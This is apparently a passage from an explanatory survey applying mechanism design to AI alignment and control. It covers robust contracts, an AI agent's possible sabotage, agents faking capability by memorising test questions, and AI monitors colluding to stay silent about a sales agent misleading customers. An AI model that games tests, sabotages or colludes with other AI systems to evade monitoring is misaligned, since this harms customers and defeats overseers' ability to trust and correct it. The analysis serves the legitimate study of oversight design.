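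The proofs also require that the designer can offer large rewards while giving up little. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* sets no upper limit on the fine in its peer scoring. If the designer could multiply the fine by at most 100, the fine could deter a lie worth 4 only when the two types' beliefs about the other agent differed by at least 0.2. The designer gives up almost nothing by raising a training score, but rewarding an agent with wider access to a customer database exposes more customers.

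### Types and actions that the designer has not listed

Most of the mechanisms assume that the designer can list the possible types and assign a probability to each. Errors in the probabilities do less damage than types missing from the list. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the cycle conditions for honesty and obedience don't depend on the designer's probabilities, which matter only for choosing among the rules that satisfy those conditions.

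In the two-cost example, the regulator designed its menu for a firm equally likely to have a unit cost of 2 or 4. If the true chance of a low cost is only 20 per cent, both types still choose the contract meant for them, and the regulator gains 17.6 on average instead of the 18.5 it would have gained from the best menu for that probability. But a firm with a unit cost of 5, which the regulator had not considered, would lose money on both contracts and leave the market.

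Overlooking some of an agent's possible actions can be more dangerous than overlooking some of its possible types. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a designer that knows some of an agent's possible actions and nothing about the rest. The designer sees only the output, and judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could bring. Carroll proves that no single contract guarantees more than the best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the output.

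Suppose the agent has a known action that produces 100 and costs it 25, and the designer offers it half the output. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. The known action is worth 50 − 25 = 25 to the agent.
2. The agent will choose some other action only if that is worth at least 25 to it.
3. No action has a negative cost, so the agent's average payment must be at least 25.
4. The designer keeps as much as it pays, so it also gets at least 25.

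If the agent receives a share α of the output, the designer is guaranteed (1 − α)/α times the agent's payoff from the known action, which is the agent's share of the output minus the cost of the action. When the known action produces 100 and costs 25, a share of 0.4 guarantees the designer 22.5 and a share of 0.6 guarantees 23.3. The best share is the square root of the ratio of cost to output, √(25/100), or one half.

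A contract that fits the known action more closely can do much worse. Suppose the designer pays 26 for an output of 100 and nothing for anything less. If the known action is the agent's only option, the designer keeps 74. But suppose the agent also has a free action that produces 100 with a probability of 4 per cent and otherwise produces nothing. This action is worth 1.04 to the agent, while the known action is worth 1, so the agent switches and the designer's average profit falls to 2.96.

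Kambhampati (2022) proves in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that choosing between contracts at random improves on Carroll's guarantee, provided that the designer regards randomising as protection against what it doesn't know. Offering a menu of contracts does not improve on the guarantee.

### When a hidden action can do great damage

Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero, so the worst an agent can do is produce nothing. He warns that the model is unsuitable if the agent could gain a great deal privately from a bad action, such as stealing everything it produces. UK AISI identifies the same gap for AI, because the result assumes the agent can't take actions like sabotage that could severely harm the designer, and nobody can rule those out for an AI agent.

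Suppose a hidden action costs the agent nothing, produces 100 with 60 per cent probability, and otherwise loses 1,000. The agent's payment can't fall below zero, so with a half share it expects 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is more than the 25 from the known action. The designer expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −370. Even an agent with no wish to cause harm would take the gamble, because it shares the gains and none of the losses, so step 4 of the argument fails.

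The designer could instead pay a share of the amount by which output exceeds the worst possible result. If the worst result is a loss of *L*, Carroll's formula then gives a best guarantee of

125 − 10√(100 + *L*).

This is 25 when *L* is zero and falls to zero when *L* is 56.25. If the agent could cause a larger loss, every contract could leave the designer worse off on average than not using the agent. With a possible loss of 1,000, even the best contract could lose the designer about 207 on average.

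The guarantee holds again if somebody can pay for the damage. Without the lower limit on payments, the provider could pay the designer 75 in advance, then keep all the output and bear all the losses, so the designer would get 75 whatever the agent did. This is the fixed-price contract from Yoo and Giannetti's model. Like liability, it fails if the provider has too few assets, because the provider might have to pay 1,075.

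Otherwise the designer has to reduce the possible loss before offering any incentive. If backups and spending limits reduced *L* from 1,000 to 20, the guarantee would be about 15. Those limits would probably also make the agent less useful. UK AISI lists how best to trade off reducing the chance of harm against preserving usefulness as an open problem.

### Keeping promises and faking strength

The designer must also keep to its rule after seeing the parties' reports, or parties will stop reporting honestly. A public regulator can put its promise into law, but a provider that sets rules for its own model can rewrite them, and the model cannot sue to enforce them.

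Commitment matters less when the designer would have no reason to change the rule after seeing an agent's score. If stronger agents are less biased, the best permission caps are the ones the designer would choose after seeing the score, so an agent can rely on them without a promise. When stronger agents were more biased in the earlier example, the best rule was a common cap of about 0.75. A designer that saw a perfect score would then want to lower the cap to 0.70, so it needs to commit to the original cap, perhaps by fixing it before the test. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* also cites work by Hart and colleagues (2017) on when voluntary disclosure of evidence achieves as much as a committed rule.

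Those caps also assume that an agent can hide a capability but not fake one. This is reasonable for a well-run test, but a weak agent can appear strong if it has memorised the questions or its provider secretly sends them to a better model. The designer then faces the licensing problem again and can charge a fee that makes faking unprofitable.

### Two kinds of private information at once

In most of the examples so far, the private information is a single number, such as a cost or a bias. When parties have private evidence as well as private preferences, it can be impossible to learn both from their reports.

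Suppose two retailers share an agent and must agree on a level of monitoring, *x*. Both want more monitoring if the agent is riskier. Each retailer *i* has some private evidence about the risk ω and its own preference θ*ᵢ* for more or less monitoring, and it loses (*x* − θ*ᵢ* − ω)². The level that minimizes their expected total loss is the average of their preferences plus the expected risk given both retailers' evidence.

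Let the second retailer's preference be 0, and suppose the first would most like a level of 0.6. There are two possible reasons for this:

| First retailer's preference | Risk suggested by the evidence | Level it wants | Best level for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The designer should choose 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. But if payments depend only on reports, the first retailer has the same options and ranks them the same way in both cases. The designer could at best make it indifferent between the two levels, and no payments can do that for every level a retailer might want. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, use this kind of example to prove that no mechanism based on reports alone can always achieve the best joint outcome while keeping every party honest. Here, honesty must remain each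 party's best choice even after it learns what the others knew, provided that the others were honest.

They delay the payments until more data arrive. Suppose that, after a year, incident records reveal the true risk. The designer then fines the first retailer an amount equal to the second retailer's loss, so the first retailer now wants to minimise the sum of the two losses. In the second row, this sum is (*x* − 0.6)² + (*x* − 0.2)², which is smallest at 0.4, so the retailer does best by telling the truth.

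If the data measure the risk only roughly, this usually still works approximately. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the most a party can gain by lying shrinks towards zero about as fast as the measurement error does. In the example, if the incident records overstated the risk by 0.1, the retailer would gain only 0.005 by exaggerating to get a level of 0.45.

The proof doesn't cover parties whose payoffs depend directly on one another's preferences. The designer may also lack data about the option it didn't choose. Suppose two advertisers bid for a slot. The first values a click at $2 and gets clicks from 1 per cent of viewers, while the second values a click at $1 and gets them from 5 per cent. The second should win. But if the winner pays the loser's value for each click, the first can claim a much higher click rate, win, and make $1 on every click. The platform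 never sees how often viewers would have clicked on the second advertiser's ad. A regulator that licenses one agent likewise lacks data on the agent it turned down.

### Principles that nobody can fully measure

Later data help only if they measure what the designer cares about. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2018) treat AI alignment as a problem of incomplete contracts. Nobody can write an ideal contract, which would specify what to do in every possible situation. A reward function is also incomplete because its designer can't foresee every situation in which the agent will use it.

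People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Gillian Hadfield gives the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The designer can't list everything that might be in its way. A human worker would avoid the obstacles without being told, because he understands what the employer would have said if asked. A salesman whose contract bans quoting false prices likewise knows he still may not hide an exit fee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can learn such implied terms.

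A designer that uses language models' estimates to measure customers' interests may get answers that depend on how it asks. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single set of values can reproduce models' numerical estimates of what a person wants. Consistency would require, for example, that if a model estimates that a customer would pay $50 for one plan and $30 for another, it also estimates that the customer would pay $20 to exchange the second for the first.

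The designer can also ask a panel of people to judge a sample of conversations. Suppose the panel flags 70 per cent of deceptive conversations and 10 per cent of honest ones. If an agent deceives nobody, the panel flags 10 per cent of its conversations, and if it deceives one customer in a hundred, the panel flags 10.6 per cent. The flag rate is an average, so a licence can enforce a limit on it. But even with 10,000 conversations, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the difference the regulator is looking for.

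If part of a principle isn't measured, the designer can enforce only the part that is. Stronger rewards for that part can then do harm by drawing effort away from the rest. The earlier advice to weaken cost incentives when customers can't judge quality addresses the same problem.

### One equilibrium or the only one

With several agents, the designer must also consider which equilibrium they will play. A mechanism partially implements an outcome if at least one equilibrium produces it, and fully implements it if every equilibrium does. The theorems in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* mostly establish partial implementation. For a single agent the difference is minor, because a small extra reward can break a tie.

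Suppose two monitors both see a sales agent mislead a customer. Each can report it or stay silent, with these payoffs:

| | Other monitor reports | Other monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 3 | 0 |
| Stay silent | 2 | 2 |

Both monitors reporting is an equilibrium, but so is both staying silent, because in each case neither gains by deviating alone. The mechanism therefore implements reporting only partially. A monitor will report only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to report.

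The designer can achieve full implementation by offering a bonus of 3 to a monitor that reports alone, and like the mediator in the earlier negotiation example, it never has to pay the bonus. But the designer must be able to check whether the agent misled the customer, or a monitor could invent a case to collect the bonus.

Even this may not be enough if the monitors can make binding agreements. Suppose the sales agent offers favours that raise each monitor's payoff to 4 when both stay silent, and the designer raises the payoff for reporting alone to 5. Reporting is still each monitor's best choice whatever the other does, but each gets 4 if both stay silent and only 3 if both report. People in this position find it hard to trust each other, but two programs that could read each other's code could each stay silent on condition that the other's code did the same. UK AISI suggests that standard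 equilibrium concepts may be too narrow for AIs that can commit in this way.

Companies can also coordinate. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their licensing model, which considers one provider at a time, does not capture this. When the parties can make binding agreements, the designer has to either ensure that they earn more together by being honest than by lying, or find evidence that doesn't come from any of them.
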